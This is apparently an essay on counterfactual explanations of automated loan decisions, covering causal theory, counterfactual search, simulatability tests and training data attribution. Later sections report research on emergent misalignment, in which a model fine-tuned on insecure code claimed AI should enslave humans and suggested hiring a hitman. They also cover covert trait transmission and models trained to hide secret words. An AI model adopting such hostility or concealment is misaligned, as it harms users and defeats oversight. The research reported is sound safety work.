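The philosopher James Woodward argued in *Making Things Happen* (2003) that an explanation has to let people answer "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions. "You scored 5 and needed 6" meets this requirement because it shows an applicant that one more point would have been enough. If she is told only "Our system assessed your application and declined it", she can't tell what would have led to another result.

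Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causation, arranges questions on a ladder with three rungs: seeing, doing and imagining. On the bottom rung, someone might ask how often people with savings get loans, and look it up in the lender's records. On the middle rung, they might ask how the approval rate would change if the lender gave every applicant savings. They can't work this out from the records alone, because people with savings may do better mainly because they also tend to have steady incomes. The applicant's question is on the top rung. The lender refused her when she applied without savings, and she wants to know whether she would have got the loan with them.

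Counterfactual questions are unusually easy to answer for software, because a lender can rerun its model on the same application with one fact changed. A human loan officer's decision can't be rerun this way. With a language model, though, the rerun shows only how likely an approval would have been, unless the lender also reuses the random numbers from the original run.

In a 2019 review of research in philosophy and psychology, Tim Miller concluded that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. The right answer depends on which alternative they have in mind. If the applicant is comparing herself with a colleague who differs only in having savings, the answer is her lack of savings. If the colleague differs only in being on a salary, the answer is her unsteady income.

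### Causes that make no difference

The simplest counterfactual theory counts a fact as a cause of a decision only if changing that fact alone would have changed the decision. This fails for an applicant whose only good fact is her savings, which give her a score of 1. A steady income would raise her score to 5, a clean record to 4, and a long-held job to 3, but the lender would still refuse her in each case. The theory therefore implies that nothing in her application caused the refusal, which can't be right. Philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined.

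The theory also fails in cases of what philosophers call pre-emption, where one cause produces an outcome before another can. Suppose the lender's software refuses anyone with a fraud flag before it checks their points, and it refuses a flagged applicant who would have scored 5. The flag plainly caused the refusal, but it made no difference to the outcome, because without it the software would have checked his points and refused him anyway.

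Pearl and Joseph Halpern, another computer scientist, repaired the theory by keeping some facts as they actually were while the suspected cause changes. In a version that Halpern published in 2015, a set of facts X caused a decision if there are other facts W for which

decision(X changed, W held at its actual values) ≠ actual decision

and no smaller part of X passes the same test. In the fraud case, one actual fact is that the points check issued no refusal, because it never ran. If the flag disappears and that fact stays, nothing refuses the applicant, so the flag was a cause. His low score was not, since raising it would leave the flag in place. For the applicant with 1 point, the causes are pairs of missing facts. A steady income and a clean record, for example, would together have brought her to 8. An earlier version of the definition counted each missing fact as a cause by itself,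 and critics kept finding cases that the definition got wrong.

This repair creates a problem for anyone explaining an AI system, because nobody can submit an application in which the fraud flag is gone but the points check still doesn't run. To find out what the system would decide in that case, an investigator has to intervene in the software and hold one of its steps fixed, as in the tests for causal abstraction. Someone who only resubmits altered applications can therefore miss a cause.

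### Explanations without a "what if"

Some accounts of explanation don't mention alternatives. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe Hempel and Oppenheim's 1948 account, in which an explanation is a sound argument with a general law among its premises. "Nobody with fewer than 6 points gets a loan, you have 5, so you get no loan" fits this account.

But such arguments can run from effect to cause, and then they don't explain the conclusion. From the lender's rule, the applicant's score and her other three facts, someone could deduce that she has no savings. Her score doesn't explain why she has none, and changing the score in the lender's database wouldn't give her any. Laws also imply what would have happened under other conditions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast "all gases expand when heated under constant pressure" with the statement that every member of a certain school board in 1964 was bald,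 which might be true by coincidence. A gas that stayed cold would have expanded if someone had heated it, but joining the board wouldn't have made anyone bald.

An explanation can also be valuable because it connects many observations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi measure this as

co-explanation = log(P(all observations | explanation) ÷ product of P(each observation | explanation))

Suppose someone explains two refusals by proposing that the lender picks a strict or a lenient rule for the whole month, with equal odds, and that only the strict rule refuses these applicants. Each refusal then has a probability of 1/2, and because the same rule decides both, the probability of both is also 1/2. If the refusals were independent, it would be 1/4. With logarithms to base 2, the co-explanation is log(0.5 ÷ 0.25) = 1 bit. This calculation uses only what happened. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat unification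 and general laws as additional merits of an explanation of a network, and still require a chain of causes.

Mathematical explanations are a better exception. A lender can't divide 23 loans equally among 3 branches because 23 isn't divisible by 3, and it makes no sense to ask what would have happened if it were. But one can still ask what would happen with 24 loans, and arithmetic alone seldom explains why a lender refuses an applicant.

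The simple theory is therefore false. A causal explanation of a decision still has to support some answers about what would have happened if things had been different, but these answers may concern changes to several facts at once or to a step inside the system. This doesn't settle which answers a legislature should require. Someone with the lender's full rule can work out all of them, while a single sentence may give only one.

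### The nearest application that succeeds

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people one or more changes to the inputs that would have led to a different decision, instead of explaining how the system works. In their example, a lender tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because her income was £30,000, and that it would have approved the loan if her income had been £45,000. They think an applicant may want to understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time, and they argue that she can do all of these without knowing the system's internal logic. A lender worried about trade secrets would not have to publish its formula.

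Their method searches for an input x′ that is as close as possible to the applicant's actual input x but gets the desired output y′:

min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the system's output and d measures the distance between the two inputs. The number λ sets how much reaching the target y′ matters. The software finds the best x′ for one value of λ, then raises λ and repeats until f(x′) is close enough to y′. This is much like training a network, except that the software adjusts the input instead of the weights.

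The result depends heavily on how one measures distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each fact by how much that fact typically varies between people, then adding up:

d(x, x′) = sum over facts k of |xₖ − x′ₖ| ÷ MADₖ

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median gap between people's values and the median value. Dividing a change by the MAD gives its distance. If the MAD is £10,000 for income and £2,000 for savings, an extra £5,000 is a distance of 0.5 for income and 2.5 for savings. This measure tends to favour changing only a few facts, so the answer fits into a short sentence. For yes-or-no facts the MAD is usually zero, so our lender would need another scale, such as counting each changed fact as 1.

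A poor choice of distance measure can produce nonsensical answers. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores, then asked what would have brought each student to an average prediction. With a plain squared distance, the answer for a student with a grade-point average of 2.7 was an average of 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at about 4. When they adjusted the distance for how much each input varies, the answer was an average of 2.9 and a much better exam score.

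For Black students, the changes the method found also included changing their race to white, which revealed that the network was using race. Wachter and colleagues warn that the absence of such a change does not show that a decision is independent of race, because the decision may depend on race even when the nearest successful input has the same race.

### One way out, or all of them

Our applicant would have been approved if she had had either savings or a steady income. If every changed fact counts as 1, both changes are equally close to her actual application, and the lender may cite either as the explanation. An explanation that cites savings is true but leaves out how rarely savings change the decision. The table shows how often each fact decides the result, out of the eight possible combinations of the other three.

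| Fact | Points | Decides the result in |
|---|---|---|
| Steady income | 4 | 5 of 8 combinations |
| No past default | 3 | 3 of 8 |
| Long-held job | 2 | 3 of 8 |
| Savings | 1 | 1 of 8 |

Savings matter only in her combination of inputs. The nearest change that would reverse a decision often involves a minor fact, because when someone narrowly misses a threshold, almost any favorable change would have been enough.

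Knowing all the ways to reverse a decision gives much more information than knowing any one of them. A set of facts is a flip if changing all of them reverses the decision and changing only some of them doesn't. A set of facts settles the decision if and only if it includes at least one fact from every flip, because the decision can be reversed while those facts stay fixed only if some flip lies entirely outside the set. The sufficient reasons are therefore the sets that include a fact from every flip and would no longer do so if any fact were dropped.

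Our applicant's flips are savings alone and steady income alone. A set that meets both has to contain both, which gives "no steady income and no savings", the sufficient reason that the ranking method found. The approval of someone with all four good facts is a better test, because no single change reverses it:

| Facts lost | New score | Contains income or clean record? | Contains income or job? | Contains clean record, job or savings? |
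|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income and savings | 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Income and job | 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Income and clean record | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clean record and job | 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These four rows are all the flips. No single fact appears in every row, but every row includes income or a clean record, and every row includes income or a long-held job. Every row also includes at least one of a clean record, a long-held job and savings. Those three add up to exactly 6 points, so none of them can be dropped. This approval therefore has three sufficient reasons, one of which doesn't involve income.

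Confirming a sufficient reason takes far more computation than confirming that a change reverses a decision. To confirm the change, a lender runs its model on the altered application, or runs it several times to allow for randomness in the output. To confirm a sufficient reason, it has to show that no change to the rest of the application would reverse the decision, which becomes infeasible for large networks. A lender using a language model can therefore truthfully tell an applicant about one change that would reverse the decision, but it usually can't know whether a smaller change would too.

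### Rival answers, useless answers and rigged ones

An applicant can have more flips than anyone would want to read. Under the mortgage rule with a hundred one-point conditions and a threshold of 51, someone with 50 points has 50 flips, one for each missing condition. Someone with 49 points has 51 missing conditions and needs any two of them, which makes 1,275 flips. Wachter and colleagues say a lender should give several varied examples, chosen for what the person can change and how likely the change is. That seems sensible, though stating the rule would be simpler in this case.

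Other answers are true but impossible to act on. The method assumes that every other fact stays constant, which may not happen in practice. Take an applicant with a past default, an unsteady income, no savings and a long-held job, who scores 2. The lender tells him that a steady income would have brought him to 6, so he leaves for a salaried job elsewhere. He now has a steady income but no long-held job, so he scores 4 and the lender refuses him. Wachter and colleagues say that their approach doesn't rely on knowing how facts in the world affect one another. They suggest calculating some changes together, such as income and career, to keep the result realistic, but someone still has to know which facts go together.

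For text, the nearest successful input may not look different from the original. Wachter and colleagues point out that their method is mathematically close to research on adversarial perturbations, which are tiny changes, many of them barely visible to people, that make a network misclassify an image. Similarly, the smallest change to a loan letter that reverses the decision might be a deleted comma. That would not help the applicant, but an auditor would want to know about it.

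A lender could also rig the answers through the scale it uses to measure changes. If it counts a change of postcode as very large, the smallest change that flips the decision will involve savings, even when a different postcode alone would have been enough. Offering several examples doesn't prevent this when the same scale produces all of them. A regulator could prevent it by fixing the scale in advance.

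Lenders worry that applicants will use these answers to manipulate the decision. Someone who learns that savings would have been enough for approval might borrow money for a day to show a healthy balance. This objection is fair when a fact is only a sign of reliability and is easy to fake. It is much weaker for facts like a steady income, since an applicant who really acquires one has become a better risk.

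### Predicting a model from its explanation

Nobody can list every change to the input that would change a language model's answer, so researchers usually test whether an explanation helps a reader predict the model's answers to related inputs. They call this counterfactual simulatability. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, applied the test to free-form explanations. They asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca. It answered yes and explained that people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that pork belly is not hard to find there.

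They scored explanations by their precision:

precision = follow-ups where the reader's prediction matches the model's answer ÷ follow-ups where the explanation implies an answer

On yes-or-no questions, where guessing would give 50%, GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81% when it wrote them before its answer and 84% when it wrote them afterwards. Precision had almost no correlation with how plausible people found the explanations (about 0.02), so training a model to write explanations that people like would not necessarily make it more predictable.

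A high score can also come from the reader's own knowledge. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) notes that it is difficult to make sure people use the explanation and not what they know about the world. Later experiments deal with this by comparing predictions made with and without the explanation. When outputs are longer, a reader may be able to predict only part of them. In an example from *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025), a model asked to summarise news explains that a summary should include the key event. A reader can predict that its summary of an article about the 2024 Olympic opening ceremony will mention the ceremony, but can't predict the wording.

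The kind of explanation matters a great deal. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had three small models answer questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5 mini then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage.

| Explanation given to the predictor | Gain in exactly correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 18 to 24 points |
| Most influential sentence in the passage | 10 to 17 points |
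| Reasons written after the answer | 3 to 4 points |
| Most influential word in the passage | −1 to +1 point |

Most of the large gain from chains of thought seems to have come from information about the passage, which any reader of the passage could use. Chains from Llama-3-8B improved predictions of that model's answers by 24 points, but they also improved predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18. On general-knowledge questions, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, by the same two researchers, found no advantage for chains of thought over reasons written afterwards. The choice of follow-up questions mattered there too. People's predictions in that experiment improved by 6 points when the follow-up added background facts, but by at most 1 point when a language model had written it.

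Mayne and colleagues had 18 models explain their decisions about patients and employees, then tested whether a model's explanation of itself is better than an outsider's. They replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. In every family, the models' own explanations produced a larger gain, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. They take this as evidence that models have information about themselves that outsiders lack. But the substitutes still delivered roughly nine-tenths of the benefit, so most of it came from a sensible account of how anyone might reach that answer. The benefit also varied by subject, from 6% for moral dilemmas to 43% for diabetes.

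### Behaviour that nobody planted

Most experiments of this kind use tidy questions or planted hints. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for odd behaviour in responses to real users' prompts. An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, flagged odd behaviour, proposed causes, and tested them by editing the prompt and collecting up to 30 new responses for each edit. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B was given a short program that picks random numbers, and in 26 of 30 responses it gave the range as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. When the investigator renamed the program's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30 responses. The model had apparently relied on the names instead of following the arithmetic. In another case, a model turned a comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt included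 the phrase "hooked on being accepted". When the phrase was changed to "love being accepted", the story stayed a comedy.

An applicant's choice of words might affect a loan decision in the same way, and neither she nor the lender would think to ask about it. Karvonen and colleagues therefore tested whether tools that read a model's activations could help. They had Claude Opus 4.8 predict whether a given edit would change the model's behaviour, either from the transcript alone or with activation oracles, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. None of the tools improved its predictions. The results were much the same with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro as the predictor.

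The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. When the edit changed the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions stated the causal link only 0.6% of the time. This fits Šekrst and Geld's complaint that a verbaliser can identify a state without explaining what it does. However, the experiment only covered tools that read the model without intervening on it, and behaviours whose cause could be found by editing the prompt. The tools might do better where no such edit exists, though this result gives no reason to expect it.

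Training can improve predictions, but so far mostly in narrow settings. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded models for reasoning that let a second model predict their answers to altered questions. This raised the second model's score by 35 points when the alteration removed a planted cue, but by only 2 points when the alterations were more varied. The improvement also didn't carry over to cues that argued against an option instead of for it.

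Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the results of their prompt edits, and these models became much better at predicting how new edits would affect their own answers, about as good as Opus 4.8 was from reading the transcript. A different model trained on the same data predicted the original model's answers just as well as the original model did, so the researchers found no sign of the self-knowledge that Mayne and colleagues report. However, Mayne and colleagues tested ordinary explanations from leading models, while Karvonen and colleagues tested yes-or-no predictions from two small ones. Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to write explanations in their own words. These helped weaker predictors but misled stronger ones, because the explanations made confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

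### Asking the model what would have changed its mind

A lender might instead ask the model what would have led it to approve the loan. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested seven models on small prediction tasks about income, house prices and heart disease. Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible inputs, so the researchers could run a model on all of them and find exactly where its answer changed. They then asked the model to alter an input so that its answer would change, and gave it the altered version in a fresh conversation to check whether it did.

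| Result | Any change allowed | Smallest change requested |
|---|---|---|
| Altered input really changed the answer (income task) | 97% | 36% |
| Model found the nearest input that would (all tasks) | 3% | 15% |

When the models could make any change, they made very large ones. When OpenAI's o3 was asked what would make it value a house above $1.5 million, it picked the largest house available in 46% of cases. That house had 10,000 square feet and the maximum number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. An equivalent answer for our applicant, that she needed a steady income, a clean record, a long-held job and savings, would be true but uninformative.

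When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the models usually changed too little. This error could do more harm, because an applicant might spend a year saving the amount in her letter and then be refused again. Unstable answers don't explain the failures. When the researchers reworded the prediction task in 50 ways for one model, 91% of the changes that had failed still failed in every version. The models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better, but the more capable models among these had no clear advantage.

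A lender can catch this kind of mistake by running the altered application before sending the letter. If the result doesn't change, the lender can try a larger amount, and if it does, a smaller one. This takes only a few runs and doesn't depend on the model's ability to predict its own behavior.

### A statement, or a chance to ask

"You would have got the loan with savings" is a fixed statement that answers only the question the lender chose. A queryable explanation lets the applicant ask her own questions. For the lender's rule, a printed table of all 16 kinds of applicant answers every question she could ask about her four facts. If the lender used a language model instead, it would have to accept altered applications and run them through the model. Chen and colleagues proposed testing explanations in conversation because people normally come to understand a system by asking follow-up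 questions.

A chatbot's replies about a decision have the same weaknesses as the model's other accounts of itself, even though the chatbot may feel like a queryable explanation. Rerunning the model on a different input shows what it actually does with that input. But each run involves a random draw, so even with 30 runs, the measured approval rate can be off by about 18 percentage points when the true chance of approval is near one half. Thirty runs would clearly show a rise from 10% to 80%, but could easily miss a rise from 40% to 50%.

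The ability to rerun the model also removes some of the need for an explanation, because nobody has to predict the result of an edit they can try, as Karvonen and colleagues admit about their own test. But an applicant with unlimited reruns would still have to think of the right edit, and she is unlikely to suspect a phrase like "hooked on". An investigator model can propose edits for her. Karvonen and colleagues report that a complete investigation, with 5 to 15 edits, costs roughly $1 to $2. A lender that refused 1,000 people a month would pay roughly $1,000 to $2,000 to investigate them all, far less than it would pay experts to trace even a quarter of those refusals with attribution graphs. Loan applications may need longer investigations than these prompts did, and the investigator's written summary can be wrong even when its measurements are right.

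Open access would also carry risks for the lender, because someone who asked enough questions could work out most of the rule, or keep rewording a letter until the model approved it. The lender could limit the number of questions, restrict them to changes in the applicant's own facts, and give regulators wider access than applicants. It would also have to run the altered applications on the version of the model that made the decision, even if it had since replaced that version.

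## Answers about other objectives and other training

When a lender reruns an altered application, the model stays the same. But an applicant who thinks the model puts too much weight on avoiding defaults wants to know whether a model with a different objective would have approved her.

She could be asking what the model would have decided if the lender's prompt had given it another goal. She could also be asking what it would have decided under the same prompt if its internal representation of its goal had been different. Or she could be asking about a model that the developer had trained on another objective or other data.

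For the lender's points rule, the three questions have the same answer. Our applicant scored 5, so lowering the threshold from 6 to 5 would get her approved. She would be approved whether a manager ordered the change, a clerk edited the stored number, or the analyst refitted the rule for a lender willing to take more risk. For a language model, the three answers can differ, and so can the effort needed to get them.

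| What changes | How to find the answer | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The instructions | Edit the prompt and rerun the model | A few runs |
| An internal representation of the goal | Edit an activation partway through a run | A few dozen runs, plus access to the model's internals and a tool for reading them |
| The training | Train another model, or estimate what it would do | From a small fine-tuning run to the full cost of the original model |

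Anyone who can send the model a prompt can try other instructions. The lender could replace "avoid defaults" with "approve anyone more likely than not to repay" and count the approvals over 30 runs. The count measures how the model responds to the new wording, but changing the wording doesn't remove anything the model learned in training. A model with a trained tendency to refuse commission workers might still refuse them under both instructions.

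### Changing "rewarded" to "penalized"

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried the internal kind of change on Claude Opus 4.6. They asked the model for a random odd number between 0 and 100. The system prompt, which a model receives before the user's message, contained a short formula that rewarded even numbers. The model always gave an odd number without the formula, but when the formula was included, it almost always gave an even one, such as 42, and never mentioned the reward.

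According to the verbaliser's descriptions, even numbers earned a reward and the request might be a test. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one token at the end of the formula. They turned the edit into a direction to add to the activation there, as they had when they replaced the rabbit with a mouse. They averaged the direction over five descriptions and repeated the procedure 10 times with new descriptions. Adding this direction made the model give odd numbers more often than adding a random direction of the same kind did, and every answer was still a number.

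The edited text for the rhyme contained the word "mouse", so that edit might simply have made the model more likely to write the word. The new edit contained nothing about odd numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore take the result as evidence that the description captured a belief the model held before choosing a number.

Šekrst and Geld prefer a weaker reading. The added direction carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as it would to a prompt saying that even numbers are penalised. On this reading, the experiment links an internal state to the choice, but that state could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a disposition towards a particular output, because the edit would affect all three in the same way.

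The weaker reading is enough for someone who only wants to know whether changing that state would change the answer, but not for an auditor who wants to report what the model was trying to achieve. The result is also fragile, since the share of even answers changed greatly with the size of the reward, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not reproduce the behaviour through Anthropic's public service.

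The goal in this case came from the prompt, so the researchers could have learned much the same thing by editing the prompt. An internal edit is more useful when the goal came from training and no prompt mentions it, as with the model that recommended chocolate for soup. But even a successful edit leaves every other effect of training in place, so it can't show what a model with different training would have done.

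### If one example had been absent

Training data attribution estimates how much particular training examples shaped an output. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) defines it as estimating how the output would change if an example were removed or given a different weight. The direct method is to delete the example, retrain and compare the two models, but that requires a new training run for every example.

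Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang adapted them to neural networks in 2017. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula as

influence(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

Here z is the training example and z′ is the output to be explained. L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a piece of text. ∇L is the gradient, which lists how quickly the loss rises as each weight increases. H, the Hessian, describes how the gradient of the average training loss changes as the weights change. Multiplying ∇L(z) by the inverse of H and dividing by the number of training examples estimates how the weights would shift if z had been absent. Multiplying this shift by the gradient for z′, entry by entry, and adding up the results, as the ᵀ indicates, gives the estimated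 change in the loss on z′.

Suppose a lender's model has a single weight, θ, which is the percentage of a loan that it predicts a commission worker will repay. The lender trains it on 100 old loans, of which 90 were repaid in full and 10 were not repaid at all. The loss is half the squared error, so training sets θ to the average, 90. For a new borrower who repays in full, the loss is (90 − 100)² ÷ 2 = 50.

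To estimate the effect of removing one defaulter, the lender needs three numbers. The gradient for the defaulter is 90 − 0 = 90, the gradient for the new borrower is 90 − 100 = −10, and H is 1. The formula gives

(−10 × 1 × 90) ÷ 100 = −9

so the loss should fall from 50 to 41. Actual retraining on the other 99 loans sets θ to 90.9 and the loss to 41.3, which is very close. But adding up the estimates for all 10 defaulters predicts a fall of 90, to a loss of −40, which is impossible. Retraining without them gives a θ of 100 and a loss of 0. The formula extends the current slope in a straight line, so it works for small changes and fails for large ones.

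Neural networks also break the formula's assumption that training reached the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss. Developers usually stop earlier, and the loss can be flat or curve downwards in some directions. The standard fixes make the calculation possible, but what it estimates is no longer exactly the effect of deleting an example and retraining. H also has a row and a column for every weight, which would mean about 2.6 × 10²⁴ entries for the larger DeepSeek-V4 model. Researchers therefore approximate H, or leave it out and compare gradients.

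### How closely the estimates match retraining

To check an attribution method, researchers remove random groups of training examples, retrain the model, and compare the order of the predicted losses with the order of the actual ones. The correlation between the two orders is the linear datamodeling score, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) uses 100 versions of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, each retrained on half of the training text.

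The best result so far is for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) calculate the influence exactly by working backwards through every training step. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a model with about 2 billion weights, and removed a random 1% of the examples. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual losses, while the older methods they tested did no better than guessing. The predictions became less accurate when they removed more examples, up to 20%, for the same reason that the loan estimate failed for all 10 defaulters.

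Explaining one output takes three to five times as much computation as the training run. A lender that refused 1,000 people a month would need the equivalent of 3,000 to 5,000 fine-tuning runs each month to explain every refusal, though explaining a few disputed cases would be feasible. The method also requires training in which small changes to the data have smooth effects, so developers may have to adjust their usual procedure. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) tries to reduce the computation by sharing work across many predictions. Even with a perfect score, the method would only predict changes in loss, and a further step would be needed to predict whether a refusal would become an approval.

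Methods that use less compute do much worse on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then removed every sentence they could find with a particular property, such as a type of grammar or a link between two entities, and trained again. For things that only the model trained on the full data had learned, they checked how many of the ten training sentences with the highest influence scores had the property.

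| What the model had learned | Share of the top ten with the property, best method |
|---|---|
| Sentences like "There are few cars" | Up to 86% |
| Questions like "Which girls ran?" | Up to 51% |
| Sentences like "The boy hurt himself" | 30% |
| Facts, from a collection of openly licensed text | 35% |
| Facts, from Wikipedia | 26% |

An ordinary keyword search did better on "The boy hurt himself", scoring 100%. Some misses were still relevant, since a sentence such as "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn the same grammar. For facts, most of the high-scoring Wikipedia sentences mentioned only one of the two entities, such as Paris without France.

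Retraining showed why it is difficult to trace facts to particular sentences. For each fact the Wikipedia model had learned, the researchers removed the sentences that mentioned both entities, and those that mentioned only one if it was fairly rare. The model's accuracy on facts that Wikipedia supported fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. A model may learn a fact from so many indirect clues that no small group of sentences is responsible. Removing text also changed other answers. For example, without "Warsaw" as a competing answer, a model could correctly name Prague as the Czech capital where the model trained on all the text had failed. Similarly, a developer that deleted hostile posts about commission workers might change decisions about other applicants.

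*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) reports a check with 270 retrained models of 67 million weights each. It warns that influence scores don't predict how large the effect of retraining will be, and may miss groups of sentences that matter only when all are removed. Attribution works better when the cause is planted in the training data. For *DATE-LM* (2025), researchers inserted false facts, for instance by replacing Italy with Canada. After retraining without the ten highest-ranked examples for each entity, the model repeated the false facts less often than after retraining without examples chosen by simpler methods.

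### The same code with a harmless purpose

Besides asking what a model would have learned without a training example, someone might ask what it would have learned from the same example in another context. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* by training a model on the same examples in a different context.

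Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security holes. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But it also gave harmful or hostile answers to 20% of selected questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. These answers included a claim that AI should enslave humans and a suggestion that an unhappy wife hire a hitman. After the same fine-tuning, the newer GPT-4.1 gave such answers about half the time.

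Training on secure code didn't have this effect. However, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that the secure and insecure sets have fewer than 5% of their prompts in common, so some of the difference could come from the tasks. Another control avoids most of this problem by using the same insecure code but having users explicitly ask for it, for instance to teach a security class. That model didn't become broadly misaligned either. Betley and colleagues also trained a model to comply with harmful requests, and it complied more often without showing the same hostility elsewhere. They concluded that both the content of the training examples and the assistant's apparent intent in them matter.

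An auditor who looked only at the code could not have predicted this result, because the code was the same in both cases. Sometimes even the whole dataset is not enough to predict such a result. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the insecure code, had it generate sequences of numbers, and removed any sequence containing one of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned, although a person reading them would see only harmless numbers.

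### Telling a model to misbehave during training

Developers can use context to prevent a model from learning unwanted behaviour. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) add a line asking for that behaviour to the training examples, then leave the line out when people use the model.

In one test, GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and it then did both on unrelated questions. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered in English if that line was absent, but still often used capitals. In another test, half of the training answers were in Spanish and half in French, and the model used Spanish about 60% of the time. When the same line was added to the Spanish half, the model reliably answered in French.

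They also added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the insecure-code examples. The resulting model was much less likely to give hostile answers to other questions, but it still wrote insecure code. A line about subtle errors in the code also reduced hostile answers. A placebo line of similar length and wording, which didn't mention errors, didn't reduce them.

Tan and colleagues think the added line makes the behaviour less surprising, which reduces the pressure to change the model as a whole. To test this, they first taught a small model to associate the names "Alice" and "Bob" with capitals and Spanish. A line that relied on such an association worked only after the model had learned it.

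These experiments are a strong reason not to use a changed instruction as evidence about changed training. The instruction "You always speak in Spanish" makes a model respond in Spanish, but including it in the training examples produced a model that spoke English. Rerunning the original model with that line to predict the result of training would have led to the wrong language.

Telling an inoculated model "You write insecure code" could still bring out the hostile behaviour, and Tan and colleagues don't know why. A second paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found in small experiments that the added line can overcorrect and push a model away from a trait. Developers therefore have to test the resulting model to see whether the line worked.

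### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Sometimes a developer already has the model needed for comparison. If a lender fine-tuned a general model on its old loans, the original model shows what would have happened without that fine-tuning. The lender can run the same application several times on each model. If the original usually approves our applicant and the fine-tuned model usually refuses her, the fine-tuning made the difference, though the lender still won't know which loans were responsible.

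Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, looked for what had changed inside the model. They gave both versions the same input x, subtracted one activation from the other, and had a verbaliser describe the result:

Δ(x) = h_later(x) − h_earlier(x)

They began with models that other researchers had fine-tuned to hide a secret word, 20 versions of each of four models. The descriptions included the secret word for most of them. The most useful activations came from tokens before the user's question, so the researchers could find the word without the model writing anything. A few of the successes were weak evidence, because the verbaliser mentioned "book" for almost every model, including those with a different secret.

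The harder test used three small models, each made broadly misaligned by fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips. An AI agent tried to work out what the fine-tuning had taught each model, and received a grade from 1 to 5.

| What the agent could use | Average grade |
|---|---|
| Activation difference lens, which reads words from the difference and steers the model with it | 3.55 |
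| Activation oracle, which answers questions about the difference | 3.18 |
| Verbaliser's descriptions of the difference | 2.67 |
| Up to five prompts to both versions, with no internal access | 1.80 |

The internal tools worked better than asking a few questions, but none came close to giving a complete account. The verbaliser tended to describe the text's style first, such as "blog-style article", and mention the financial advice only in passing, so the agent often missed the advice.

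The method also depends on the two versions being similar. The verbaliser was unusable on a coding model trained on 5.5 trillion more tokens than the model it was built for. Among the lightly fine-tuned models, its reconstructions worsened most on the largest, which had 70 billion weights. A lender could use such a tool to check its own light fine-tuning, but the tool is unlikely to explain the difference between one generation of models and the next.

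### The same data can produce different models

Two training runs on the same data can produce different models, because chance affects the initial weights and the order of the examples. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) therefore ask how changing the data would alter the whole distribution of possible outcomes. An example can change that distribution greatly without moving its average, for instance by making both approvals and refusals more extreme.

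Suppose a developer trains ten models with a set of forum posts about commission workers and ten without. Four of the first group approve our applicant, and seven of the second do. This is only weak evidence that the posts hurt her chances, because if every model had an even chance of approving her regardless of its data, a gap of three or more would arise by luck about 26% of the time. With one model of each kind, the developer could learn almost nothing about a small effect. *f-INE* (2025) warns of the same problem with influence scores, since an example that seems unimportant in one training run may matter in the next.

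Ilyas and Engstrom split the average error of any prediction about retraining into two parts:

average squared error = (prediction − average outcome)² + variance between runs

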